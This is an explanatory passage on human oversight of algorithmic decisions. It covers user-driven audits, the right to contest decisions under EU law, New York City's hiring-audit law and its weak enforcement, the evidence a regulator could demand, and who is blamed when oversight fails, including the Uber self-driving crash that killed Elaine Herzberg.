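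According to DeVos and colleagues, experts overlook harms partly because they may lack the cultural background to know where to look, and because some harms appear only when people use a system in ways or social settings that an outside auditor didn't anticipate. For example, users discovered that a Google Images search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returned mostly photos of Black women. Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) point out in *End-User Audits* that experts can test only the hypotheses they think of.

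DeVos and colleagues recruited 23 people to study how users look for such harms. The participants first searched Google Images for about an hour while thinking aloud, then kept a diary for 14 days, and later discussed some of the cases in workshops. They reported 160 possible harms involving gender, race, disability, class, age, religion and other characteristics.

The researchers divide the process into three stages: getting an idea of where to look, working out whether a result is harmful, and seeking a remedy. Personal experience strongly influenced where participants looked and how they interpreted what they found. A group may therefore overlook harms that none of its members has experienced. Working together helped participants make sense of ambiguous cases.

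The number of reports doesn't show how many of these harms experts would have missed. Lam and colleagues provide more direct evidence with a tool they built called IndieLabel. People without technical training used it to examine Perspective API, a widely used system that rates how toxic a text is. According to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, these users found the problems that experts already knew about and others that nobody had flagged before. This suggests that user audits can add to expert audits, although someone still has to check whether a newly suspected problem is systematic.

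Generative AI makes it harder for users to tell whether an offensive output is typical or rare. An image generator can produce different pictures from the same prompt, so users have to repeat the prompt many times to find out. A shared platform such as WeAudit could help them pool these attempts, but it would need to collect ordinary results as well as bad ones so that people could calculate how often the bad ones occur.

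User audits may also attract an unrepresentative group. DeVos and colleagues invited every man who completed their screening questionnaire, but still had twice as many women as men. Nobody who applied described themselves as "very conservative". The researchers suspect that the topic attracts people affected by algorithmic bias. This may help an audit find harms, since these people know where to look. But the number of reports about each group partly depends on who took part, so it is a poor guide to which group the system treats worst.

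The work is also often unpaid. DeVos and colleagues paid each of their 23 participants $5 per diary report for up to six reports, so they paid for at most 138. Participants submitted 160, so at least 22 were unpaid. Twitter's users did for free some of the testing that the company said it should have done better before launch.

A user audit also doesn't oblige the company to act. In Bovens's terms, Twitter's users could ask questions and pass judgment, but the only consequence they could impose was bad publicity. They couldn't make the company run the larger test or publish the results. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) adds that participants may have no explicit or consistent goal, so a company could satisfy some of them and ignore the rest. When a company commissions an audit, at least someone inside has asked for the results.

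### What contestability means

Auditors look for patterns in a system's decisions, but someone who didn't get a loan usually wants the bank to reconsider that one decision. *Contestability* is the degree to which people can challenge a system's decision and have it changed.

In *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), Lyons and colleagues analysed responses to a discussion paper on AI. The respondents disagreed on whether contestability is valuable in itself or only as a means to an end, but they saw it as a way to protect individuals, who have less power than the organisation making decisions about them. Most wanted the procedures for contesting AI decisions to be the same as those for human decisions, with an emphasis on human review.

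In 2022, Kars Alfrink and colleagues described contestability as a form of procedural justice that gives people a voice. On this view, designers should make systems open to challenge from the start. Yurrita (2023) argues in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* that people need explanations of why an organisation developed and deployed a system, as well as of its results.

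For example, when a formula determined England's exam grades in 2020, a narrow right to challenge would only have let students appeal their own grades, while a broader right could have let them challenge the formula before it produced any grades.

### One appeal, step by step

Suppose Kim applies online for a loan to buy a house, and the bank's software refuses the application. An appeal could then go as follows:

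1. *Notice.* A few hours later, Kim receives an email with the refusal. If the email doesn't mention the software, Kim may not realise that there is an automated decision to contest.
2. *Reasons.* The bank explains how much each factor counted and what would have changed the result. Kim learns that the main problem was a low credit score.
3. *Submission.* Kim replies that the score includes a debt belonging to someone with the same name, and attaches proof.
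4. *Human review.* An employee with the authority to approve the loan examines the application and the new document.
5. *Remedy.* The bank approves the loan and corrects the record, so that the same mistake doesn't affect Kim's next application. It also checks whether it has confused other customers.

The reviewer may still defer to the software's refusal, but Kim's proof gives the reviewer a fact that the software didn't have. This kind of information helped Allegheny County's call screeners.

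The design of an appeal process can prevent people from raising some objections. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 58 people what they would contest about a refused home loan. Twenty-eight mentioned the factors behind the decision or how they were weighted, and ten objected to the use of AI. A form that only lets applicants correct personal details would not help someone who thinks the bank shouldn't consider education at all.

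### The rights in EU law

Three EU rules provide parts of this process:

| Rule | Decisions it covers | What people can demand | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Solely automated decisions with significant effects, where a contract or explicit consent permits them | Human intervention, a chance to express their view, and a way to contest the decision | How thoroughly the person must review the case |
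| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions with significant effects that a deployer bases on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if the person believes they harm health, safety or fundamental rights | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Whether anyone has to reconsider the decision |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | An online platform's decisions to remove or restrict content, suspend accounts or stop payments, and its decisions on users' reports of content | A free electronic complaints system for at least six months, and a reversal if the complaint is justified | How much a person must contribute to the review |

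Article 22(3) applies only if a decision counts as solely automated, which the SCHUFA judgment made easier to establish. If a loan officer really makes the decision, the applicant can't use this article to demand a review.

Article 86 fills part of this gap, because it can apply even when a person made the final decision. But it only gives Kim a right to an explanation. Kim would need another right, or the bank's cooperation, to get the decision changed.

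To challenge a decision under the GDPR, people need to know the reasons for it, but Yurrita and colleagues noted in 2023 that the regulation didn't explicitly guarantee an explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that people can demand to know the procedure and principles actually applied to their data.

The Digital Services Act provides the most complete procedure of the three. Platforms must handle complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and may not decide them solely by automated means. These rules still allow an employee to approve the software's recommendation in a few seconds.

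### How many errors appeals correct

A platform can report how many appeals succeed, but this figure is as hard to interpret as an override rate. Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them by mistake. Five hundred people appeal, 300 of whom had their posts removed by mistake. The reviewers restore 200 of these 300 posts and 10 that broke the rules.

The success rate is 42%, which might suggest either that the platform makes terrible decisions or that its appeals work well. In fact, 90% of its removals were correct, and appeals fixed only 20% of its mistakes. The share of mistakes that appeals fix is

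share of wronged people who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed.

Here that is 30% × 67%, or about 20%. A platform could raise the success rate of appeals by making them so tedious that only people with an obvious case file one, but it would then fix fewer mistakes.

Appeals also reveal mainly the errors that someone has a reason to report. Kim may contest a wrong refusal, but a person who received a loan by mistake is unlikely to complain. The Digital Services Act partly addresses this problem by letting people who reported a post complain if the platform leaves it up. A bank would find most mistaken approvals only through its own checks.

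### What makes a decision seem fair

Kim is a fictional loan applicant from the main experiment by Yurrita and colleagues. All 267 participants read that a bank had refused Kim's loan. The researchers randomly varied whether Kim got an explanation, whether an employee checked decisions the software was unsure about, and whether Kim could appeal. They also varied whether the loan was for a house or a holiday.

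Participants rated the fairness of the information Kim received and of the procedure. Explanations made the information seem fairer, and the chance to appeal made the procedure seem fairer. Ratings of the procedure predicted overall fairness more strongly than ratings of the information did.

Human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair the procedure seemed. The data were about seven times as likely if oversight made no difference as if it did. Exploratory analyses suggested that oversight made the process seem slightly less consistent and more biased. But 75 participants asked for more human involvement. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that people may regard any process that starts with an algorithm as non-human. Another possible explanation is that participants assumed nobody had looked at Kim's case, because the employee looked only at uncertain ones.

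The experiment included two kinds of appeal. In one, Kim could submit new information, but the same decision-maker reconsidered the case. In the other, a new person decided, but only on the basis of the original information. Participants judged whether Kim had a voice in the process and influence over the outcome on a scale from −3 to 3:

| | No appeal | New information, same decision-maker | Same information, new person |
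|---|---|---|---|
| Kim had a voice | −1.84 | −0.81 | −0.65 |
| Kim had influence over the outcome | −1.69 | −1.21 | −1.30 |

All the averages are negative, so participants on average thought Kim had little say, even with an appeal. Many wanted Kim to be able to talk to someone at the bank. The experiment didn't test an appeal that combined new information with a new reviewer, which would be closer to the appeal in Kim's example.

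Some of the benefit of appeals came from how the study measured it. One of the seven questions about the procedure asked, in effect, whether Kim could have the decision corrected, and appeals made by far the biggest difference on that question. The participants also came from English-speaking backgrounds in richer countries. They were judging a stranger's loan, and people might react differently to losing their own house.

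### Why seeming fair isn't the same as correcting errors

The experiment couldn't measure whether explanations, oversight or appeals corrected mistakes. Participants never learned whether the refusal was right, and nobody carried out an appeal. An appeal process can therefore make a bank seem fairer even if its reviewers reject every justified complaint. If a bank rechecked all its refusals and corrected half of its mistakes without telling applicants, they would have no reason to think better of it.

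People can also consider a process fair for the wrong reasons. Thirty-nine participants thought that algorithms help remove human bias from decisions, although an algorithm can reproduce bias from its training data. Yurrita and colleagues warn that organisations could use explanations to make a system seem fairer than it is. They want *appropriate* perceptions of fairness, meaning that people consider a system fair when it is fair. This resembles appropriate reliance on an AI's advice.

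Perceptions of an appeal process still matter because people who distrust it may not use it, and then their cases never reach a reviewer. A procedure that gives people no chance to respond can also wrong them even when the result is correct. But a bank that wants to know whether its appeals correct errors needs more than satisfaction ratings. It could have experienced staff reassess a random sample of refused applications, including ones that nobody appealed, without seeing the software's verdict, to estimate how many mistakes the appeals had missed.

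In a later study, *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) found that people wanted help understanding and challenging the decision, and wanted the right parties to take responsibility. An adviser who helps Kim spot the mistaken debt and collect the proof could make a justified appeal more likely and give the reviewer better grounds to grant it.

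## How organisations and regulators check that oversight works

Kim's appeal can succeed only if the bank employs reviewers, gives them time and lets them overrule the software. Managers make these decisions long before Kim applies, and reviewing one refusal isn't enough to tell whether they made them well. Institutional oversight is meant to check this. It examines whether and how an organisation may use a system, and either the organisation itself or an outside regulator can carry it out.

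### Who decides inside a company

*Exploring Human-in-the-Loop Themes in AI Application Development* (Suksakul, Kittichaikoonkij and colleagues, 2026) examines how human oversight takes shape while companies build AI applications. Two engineers wrote diaries reconstructing the development of a customer-support chatbot they had worked on at a software company. The researchers also interviewed eight AI experts from universities and industry.

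In the chatbot project, managers set the priorities, support staff knew how to solve customers' problems, software engineers knew what the company could deploy, and an AI engineer coordinated them all. But across the diaries and interviews, the authority to decide shifted with the task, people's expertise and their confidence in the system's output. People often made decisions beyond their formal roles.

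The chatbot's first version answered questions from the company's manuals, and its answers often differed from what support staff did in practice. The team rebuilt it and gave support staff a web page where they could update topics and record questions the chatbot hadn't resolved. Support staff were best able to recognise bad answers, and they could now help prevent them, which the statistics tutors could hardly do for most of their semester. However, informal authority is hard to inspect. If a harmful answer reached a customer, each team member might give an investigator a different account of who could have stopped it.

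Teams did less oversight when time and money were short. Limited staff, tight computing budgets and deadlines led them to narrow their projects and postpone improvements they considered non-critical. Human evaluation of outputs took a lot of time, so teams used it selectively, particularly when automated metrics disagreed with what they saw in operation. An error that affected neither the metrics nor daily operations could easily have escaped human review.

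The study describes recurring themes and few specific incidents, so it can't show how often people skipped checks because of deadlines. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own networks. People describing their own projects may also be more willing to mention a difficult trade-off than a check they skipped.

A company can use a checklist to set out the steps that nobody may skip. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) worked on one for AI fairness in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*. But a completed checklist shows only that someone ticked the boxes. In a 2026 Oxford Internet Institute podcast, the legal scholar Johann Laux imagined an employer who hands an overseer two sheets of paper about bias and errors, then ticks off "instructed". The employer would have to test the overseer afterwards to learn whether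 the instructions work. Laux conceded that such tests are slow and expensive, while checklists are cheap and easy to use across a large company.

### A hiring law with a way out

In July 2023, New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results by race and gender every year. The employer must post the audit on its website and tell applicants about the tool.

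The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, explain that the city's rules count a tool if the employer does any of the following:

- relies solely on the tool's score, ranking or other simplified output
- gives that output more weight than any other criterion
- uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including human decisions

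Suppose an employer bases a hiring decision 40% on an AI score, 40% on an interview and 20% on the applicant's CV. The score doesn't outweigh the interview, so the employer needs no audit. If the score counted for 45% and the interview for 35%, the employer would need one, even with the same software. The employer sets these weights, describes them and decides for itself whether the law applies.

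Ben Fichter, whose firm audits hiring tools, said many employers argued that their tool "doesn't entirely replace human decision-making", according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024). That argument isn't sufficient under the rules, because the law can also cover a tool that outweighs every other criterion. But the law firm Fisher Phillips says in *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* that employers can properly treat themselves as exempt if human managers play the predominant role. The firm also describes proposed state bills that would close this gap and let applicants sue employers, developers and vendors.

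The definition relies on the managers' stated role. A company may give the score a modest weight on paper while its recruiters, short of time, seriously consider only the highest-ranked applicants. The score then has more influence than its official weight suggests, but nobody outside the company can see this. The employer can therefore be exempt from having the software checked because of human involvement that may have little effect.

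Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators act as job seekers and examine 391 employers. They found audits posted by 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (about 3%). The rest did not necessarily break the law, since an employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might consider its tool exempt, might still be looking for an auditor, or might have kept its audit results private. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that they could count employers that visibly complied but not those that failed to.

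In nearly all the posted audits, the tool passed the 80% test from Laux and Ruschemeier's hiring example, which is also a rule of thumb in American employment law. These good results may reflect who publishes more than how hiring software performs in general. Local Law 144 doesn't require a tool to pass, but publishing a failure could help someone bring a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum fine for not publishing an audit at $547,500 a year and note that a lawsuit could cost much more.

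Publication was still uncommon a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, that were public by early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

Even a published audit can be hard to assess. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules largely let auditors decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their tools, so neither they nor their auditors usually have the vendor's training data. Because the audit concerns the software's results, it also doesn't show whether a recruiter would notice a bad recommendation.

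### What the city's regulator missed

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

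The department had received two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The low number is weak evidence that employers were complying, because applicants can't complain about software they don't know exists. Those who do know may not reach the right office. The Comptroller's auditors made 12 test calls to 311, the city's helpline, and operators misdirected three quarters of them.

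The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's team reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance, a figure that RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) also gives. These were suspected breaches, and one company could account for several. The difference still suggests that the department's reviews were too superficial to find problems that another public body could find.

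According to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular difficulty when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. More inspections would help, but inspectors who see only websites would still face null compliance.

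The city has a similar problem with its own AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that the city has only partly followed advice it received in 2023, and that it relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use. A city spokesperson said this year's report documented a record number of tools, which could reflect better reporting, more use of AI, or both.

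### Evidence a regulator could demand

The EDPS wants external auditors to examine the people who oversee a system as well as the system. It also calls for standard measures of how well they do it. A regulator could start by asking for five kinds of evidence, all of which an organisation could manipulate:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | How an organisation could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | How many known errors overseers catch | Plant obvious errors, warn the staff, or test only the best people |
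| Override logs and the tool's known accuracy | Whether staff override too rarely or too often | Set a quota for overrides, or quote a flattering accuracy figure |
| Time per case | Approvals too fast for anyone to have read the case | Make staff wait before they click, or let them leave cases open |
| Staffing | Whether reviewers have enough hours for their caseload | Count people with other duties, or report a quiet week |
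| Authority to stop | Who has stopped the system, how long it took and what happened to them | Stage a drill with a manager's consent arranged beforehand |

The most direct way to test oversight is to plant errors and see whether people catch them. In X-ray security screening, Threat Image Projection inserts realistic images of fictional threats at unpredictable moments, and screeners learn immediately whether they caught them. This keeps screeners alert and measures their performance. A hospital could similarly plant false outputs among its CT tool's results, if it made sure to withdraw each one before it affected a patient.

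A few planted errors aren't enough to measure someone's hit rate precisely. If a radiologist catches eight out of ten, her true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If she catches 80 out of 100, the range narrows to between 71% and 87%. But at one planted error per 100 scans, planting 100 errors takes 10,000 scans. The hospital could get an answer sooner by pooling several radiologists' results, though a good average might hide one person who catches almost nothing. It could also plant errors more often, but people may catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common, so the test could overstate the share they normally catch. The regulator also needs the false-alarm rate.

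Override logs become more useful once the regulator knows how often the tool is wrong. Suppose it is wrong in 10% of cases and staff override it in 5%. Even if every override was correct, they caught at most half of the errors. In general,

hit rate ≤ override rate / the tool's error rate.

If staff instead overrode 20% of the same tool's outputs, at least half of those overrides must have rejected correct outputs. A regulator can establish these limits without judging any individual decision. The error rate has to come from similar cases, though, so a vendor's figure from another hospital may not apply.

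This method is harder to use on forecasts. An audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. If police protect a woman whom the system rates as high risk and she is not harmed, the forecast may have been wrong, or the protection may have worked.

A regulator should ask for the whole range of times per case rather than an average. An average of 60 seconds could mean a reviewer approved nine cases in five seconds each and spent more than nine minutes on the tenth. What counts as too fast depends on the task. In one of the EDPS's examples, checking that a photo shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver committed an offence.

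A regulator can check staffing before anyone starts work. If an agency expects 1,440 decisions a day and has two reviewers working six hours each, the reviewers will have 30 seconds per decision. The regulator can then ask whether an experienced reviewer could read a typical file in that time.

Authority to stop a system is harder to judge from records. If nobody has ever stopped the system, it may have worked well, or staff may have feared the consequences of stopping it. An unannounced drill would show whether the person named in the policy can stop the system without first getting a manager's approval.

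When managers game one measure, another often reveals it. An override quota raises the number of overrides, but it doesn't help staff recognise planted errors. A compulsory wait makes each case take longer, and the staffing figures may then show that the reviewers couldn't have finished their caseload. A regulator therefore learns more from several imperfect measures than from a single target that managers can optimise.

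### The EDPS's advice and the missing standard

The EDPS also recommends ways to improve oversight before measuring it. Organisations should give overseers stable and healthy working conditions, enough time, and freedom from reprisals when they override the system. Training should include real examples of the system's failures and explain how to respond. In one study the EDPS cites, direct experience of failures during training reduced automation bias. Overseers should also know whether to worry more about false alarms or missed problems.

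When there are too many decisions to review individually, the EDPS suggests checking a sample. These checks usually happen after the decisions have taken effect, and they may miss problems that affect a small group. If a benefits agency reviews a random 1% of 10,000 decisions, and 200 of the 10,000 concern people with a particular disability, the sample will include only about two of those 200. The EDPS therefore wants samples that represent different groups, with closer scrutiny of high-risk and low-confidence cases.

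For important decisions, it suggests the "four-eyes principle", under which two people check each case. The second person can review the first one's decision, or both can review the case in parallel without knowing what the other decided. Parallel review prevents the first opinion from influencing the second, but the organisation still has to decide what happens when the two reviewers disagree.

In the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no answers were wrong, and a reviewer working alone, with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, left 115 wrong answers. Suppose two such reviewers check the same answers in parallel and their mistakes are unrelated. If either can reverse an answer, they catch 84% of the errors but also reverse 19% of the correct answers, leaving about 189 wrong. If both must agree, they catch only 36% of the errors but reverse just 1% of the correct answers, leaving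 about 42 wrong. Two reviewers often miss the same errors, however, so the second may add less than this calculation suggests. The organisation also pays for twice as many reviews.

The EU's harmonised standards could turn such advice into specific tests. In the February 2026 podcast, Laux said they were still missing, and that ISO, the international standards organisation, was not close to finishing its own standard on human oversight. Ali Shah, who leads Accenture's responsible AI practice and used to work for the UK's data protection regulator, said ISO and the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were trying to produce standards that companies could apply in practice. If these standards require only instructions and a named overseer, companies could comply without finding out whether anyone catches errors.

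### Approval before use

Green thinks a government agency should have to produce this kind of evidence before it uses an algorithm for high-stakes decisions. His proposal for institutional oversight has two stages.

In the first stage, the agency justifies the algorithm in writing. Some uses are unacceptable however accurate the software is. Green's examples are facial recognition and predictive policing, which scholars and communities want banned. For other uses, the agency considers how much the decision depends on individual judgment and whether rigorous, transparent tests show that the algorithm is reliable. If a decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. If it needs little judgment and the algorithm is reliable, the decision should rely mainly on the algorithm, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. In the remaining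 cases, people should decide unless research shows that the algorithm helps them.

Green's proposal would also require the agency to show that its staff can work with the algorithm. He suggests starting with quick experiments on laypeople, then testing the people who do the job, at first in a laboratory. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring staff after launch, such as checking whether they override the algorithm more often for one racial group. Green wrote in 2022 that no existing policy required tests of people and algorithms together before deployment.

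In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve it. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires departments to get the city council's permission to use surveillance technology. They must first publish a report on its intended use and effects, which the council discusses at a public meeting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the "notice-and-comment" procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how the final rule responds to them.

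Green's proposal would avoid the main weakness of Local Law 144. If an agency needs permission first, using an algorithm without a published justification is a breach, whereas in New York a missing audit doesn't necessarily mean that an employer has broken the law. But the proposal concerns governments. Private employers have no equivalent of a city council, so lawmakers would need some other body to approve their hiring tools.

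The tests would be expensive, especially for a small town that wants to buy one piece of software. Green would require them only for high-stakes uses. Towns could share results, but he points out that people's responses to an algorithm depend on local details, so a tool that works in one office may fail in another. Laboratory tests can also mislead. The call screeners in Allegheny County knew things from the phone call that weren't in the file, so an experiment that gave laypeople only the file might have underestimated the screeners.

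Some councils may also lack the expertise to assess the evidence. New York's department missed problems that the Comptroller's auditors found, even though it had one specific law to enforce. Councillors judging a statistical report on a child-welfare algorithm may rely on the agency that wants to use it, or on the vendor. They would need independent experts, which would add to the cost. Without them, councils could routinely approve systems without properly checking the evidence.

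Approval also takes time, and the delay does harm if the algorithm is better than what it replaces. If Rittenhouse and colleagues are right that Allegheny's tool narrowed racial gaps in investigations, a year's delay would have meant another year with the wider gaps. But a delay can also stop a harmful system before it reaches thousands of people, as it might have with Robodebt. Green notes that an agency can improve its work in other ways while it waits. Nobody has measured whether the harm his process prevented would outweigh the benefits it delayed, so a city might sensibly try it first on a few high-stakes systems.

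Green asks whether a use of an algorithm is acceptable before asking whether anyone can supervise it, because he doesn't think better evidence about overseers can justify every algorithm. Even if people became excellent at correcting a surveillance system's mistakes, the system could still violate rights, and its critics might find it harder to have it banned.

### Institutionalised distrust

Democracies limit officials' terms and let courts review their decisions because officials can be mistaken or self-interested. In a 2023 paper, Laux applies this idea, which he calls "institutionalised distrust", to the people who oversee AI. The EDPS summarises his six principles:

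- *Justification:* The organisation reports why it needs the system and what it expects from it.
- *Periodic mandates:* Overseers serve for limited terms or rotate.
- *Collective decisions:* Several people or bodies share the supervision.
- *Limited competence:* Each body has a narrow mandate, so that none gains too much power.
- *Accountability in law:* People can challenge the organisation in court.
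- *Transparency:* The organisation discloses how its oversight works, whether it is genuine or symbolic, and what tests of it have found.

Under the transparency principle, a New York employer that claimed its managers kept control of hiring would have to publish evidence of how the managers used that control. Green relies mainly on a decision made before the system goes into use, while Laux's principles also apply to the people who oversee it afterwards.

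These principles also have drawbacks. Rotation may prevent an auditor from growing too close to a vendor, but it can also remove her just as she has learned which scans the CT tool gets wrong. Committees are too slow to check each patient's result. Narrow mandates can leave gaps if each body assumes that another is responsible for a problem. Adding people may not help when they share the same incentives. The EDPS warns that institutionalised distrust may fail in an organisation whose norms are biased.

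Laux describes the principles as scaffolding for local arrangements and doesn't claim they make AI free of risk. For example, a hospital could keep the radiologists who know the CT tool well and rotate only the outside auditor who tests them.

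## Who is held accountable when oversight fails

Auditors and well-trained overseers can prevent some failures but not all. When people ask afterwards whose fault a failure was, they may be asking who caused the harm, who deserves moral blame for it, who is legally liable for compensation or punishment, or who is accountable in Bovens's sense. The answer to each question can be a different party.

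Suppose a faulty update makes a hospital's CT tool miss a bleed, and the radiologist signs the report without opening the images. The vendor and the radiologist both helped cause the harm. She deserves blame if she could have looked and chose not to, but less if her manager had assigned her twice as many scans as anyone could read. The patient may be able to claim compensation from the hospital, because many legal systems make employers liable for their employees' negligence. A clinical safety officer who was away that week may have to explain the case to the regulator.

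### The problem of many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, lists them as many hands, bugs, blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it. The problem of many hands arises when so many people contribute to a system that nobody seems to have done enough to deserve the blame. For example, a programmer can truthfully say that a tester approved the code, the tester that a manager cut the testing short, and the manager that an executive had fixed the release date.

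Nissenbaum's example of the problem of many hands was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. If a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine released radiation but displayed an error that suggested it hadn't, so the technician gave another dose. So many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that it was hard to say which of them were responsible. People still sued the manufacturer, because a company can be held accountable even when it's hard to identify the responsible individuals inside it.

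### Moral crumple zones

Elish argues that the person closest to an automated system can absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the technology's reputation. She compares this to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She developed the idea from two accidents that happened long before today's AI systems.

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Maintenance workers accidentally cut off a flow of water, the reactor shut itself down as designed, and then a relief valve jammed open and let cooling water drain away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor, so the operators relied on the level in another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the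 accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. It emerged later that the plant's managers had known about a clogged pipe for weeks and had kept the reactor running.

In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the aircraft's computer handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The plane's angle became so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned, which wrongly suggested that lowering the nose was a mistake. All 228 people on board died. French investigators also found problems with the system's feedback and the crew's training, but American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus had already started replacing sensors of this type because of icing,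 but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

Elish attributes part of the problem to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then can't cope, the failure is by definition the pilot's alone. Nobody certifies the pilot and autopilot as a combined system, although that combination is what failed on Flight 447.

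The operators made serious mistakes in both accidents, so Elish's argument is about how much of the blame they received. She expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a widely publicised accident, when an operator could have acted and the technology worked as designed. By the time the public learned of the Therac-25 accidents, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced them to the software, and the technicians could not have seen the fault. Elish's explanation is plausible, but she derived it from the same few cases it explains, which she chose because they were well known.

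Edmond Awad and colleagues studied how people assign blame in "Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes" (2020). Participants read about hypothetical crashes in which a car had killed a pedestrian while a person and a machine shared control. When only one of the two had made a mistake, participants blamed that one more. When both had made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. Participants might have divided the blame differently if they had also read about a company's staffing and safety decisions.

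### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over if the software failed.

The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. But she was outside a crosswalk, and the software was not programmed to account for pedestrians there. It kept changing its classification of her, so it couldn't predict her path, and it detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. At the road's speed limit of 45 miles per hour, a car covers about 370 feet in 5.6 seconds and 80 feet in 1.2 seconds. Stopping from that speed takes roughly 100 feet of hard braking, plus the distance the car travels while the driver reacts. A warning at 1.2 seconds would have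 come too late for even an attentive driver to stop the car.

Fortune (2019) reports that Vasquez was watching a video on a mobile device. According to KTNV, she told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere" on a dimly lit street. But the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, notes that street lights lit the road.

The NTSB's investigators also examined Uber's decisions before the crash. The Volvo Uber modified came with automatic emergency braking and a function that detected whether the driver was alert, but Uber's setup disabled both whenever its own software was driving. Streetsblog USA reports that Uber considered the Volvo's braking incompatible with its software, and that Uber admitted it had underestimated how difficult the drivers' job was. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of safety drivers per car from two to one, while General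 Motors' Cruise used two. The unit that ran the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. It treated Uber's shortcomings as contributing factors. These included the company's failure to deal with what the agency called "automation complacency" (BusinessLIVE, *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*, 2023).

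The legal outcomes for Uber and Vasquez were further apart than these findings. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, more than five years after the crash, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday (2023) reports. If she completes the probation, her felony conviction can become a misdemeanor.

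### Was the safety driver responsible?

Vasquez only partly met Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight. She had causal power over the car, because she could take control by turning the wheel or pressing a pedal. She had no such power over how many drivers were assigned to the car or whether its automatic emergency braking was enabled. She lacked epistemic access to the danger, but mainly because she wasn't looking at the road. She may have wanted to avoid a crash, but watching a video didn't fit the intentions the job required.

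Self-control is the hardest condition to judge. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles could be too dull to hold anyone's attention, which would undermine self-control. But minds wander involuntarily, whereas Vasquez had to choose to play a video. The car had also been driving itself for only about 19 minutes when it hit Herzberg. Still, Vasquez could have learned from many quiet trips that nothing was likely to happen.

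The best argument for holding her responsible is that her main job was to watch the road, and she could have done it. If she had been watching, she would probably have had several seconds to see Herzberg before the software recognised an emergency. By the tracing argument, she is responsible for what she failed to see because she chose to play the video.

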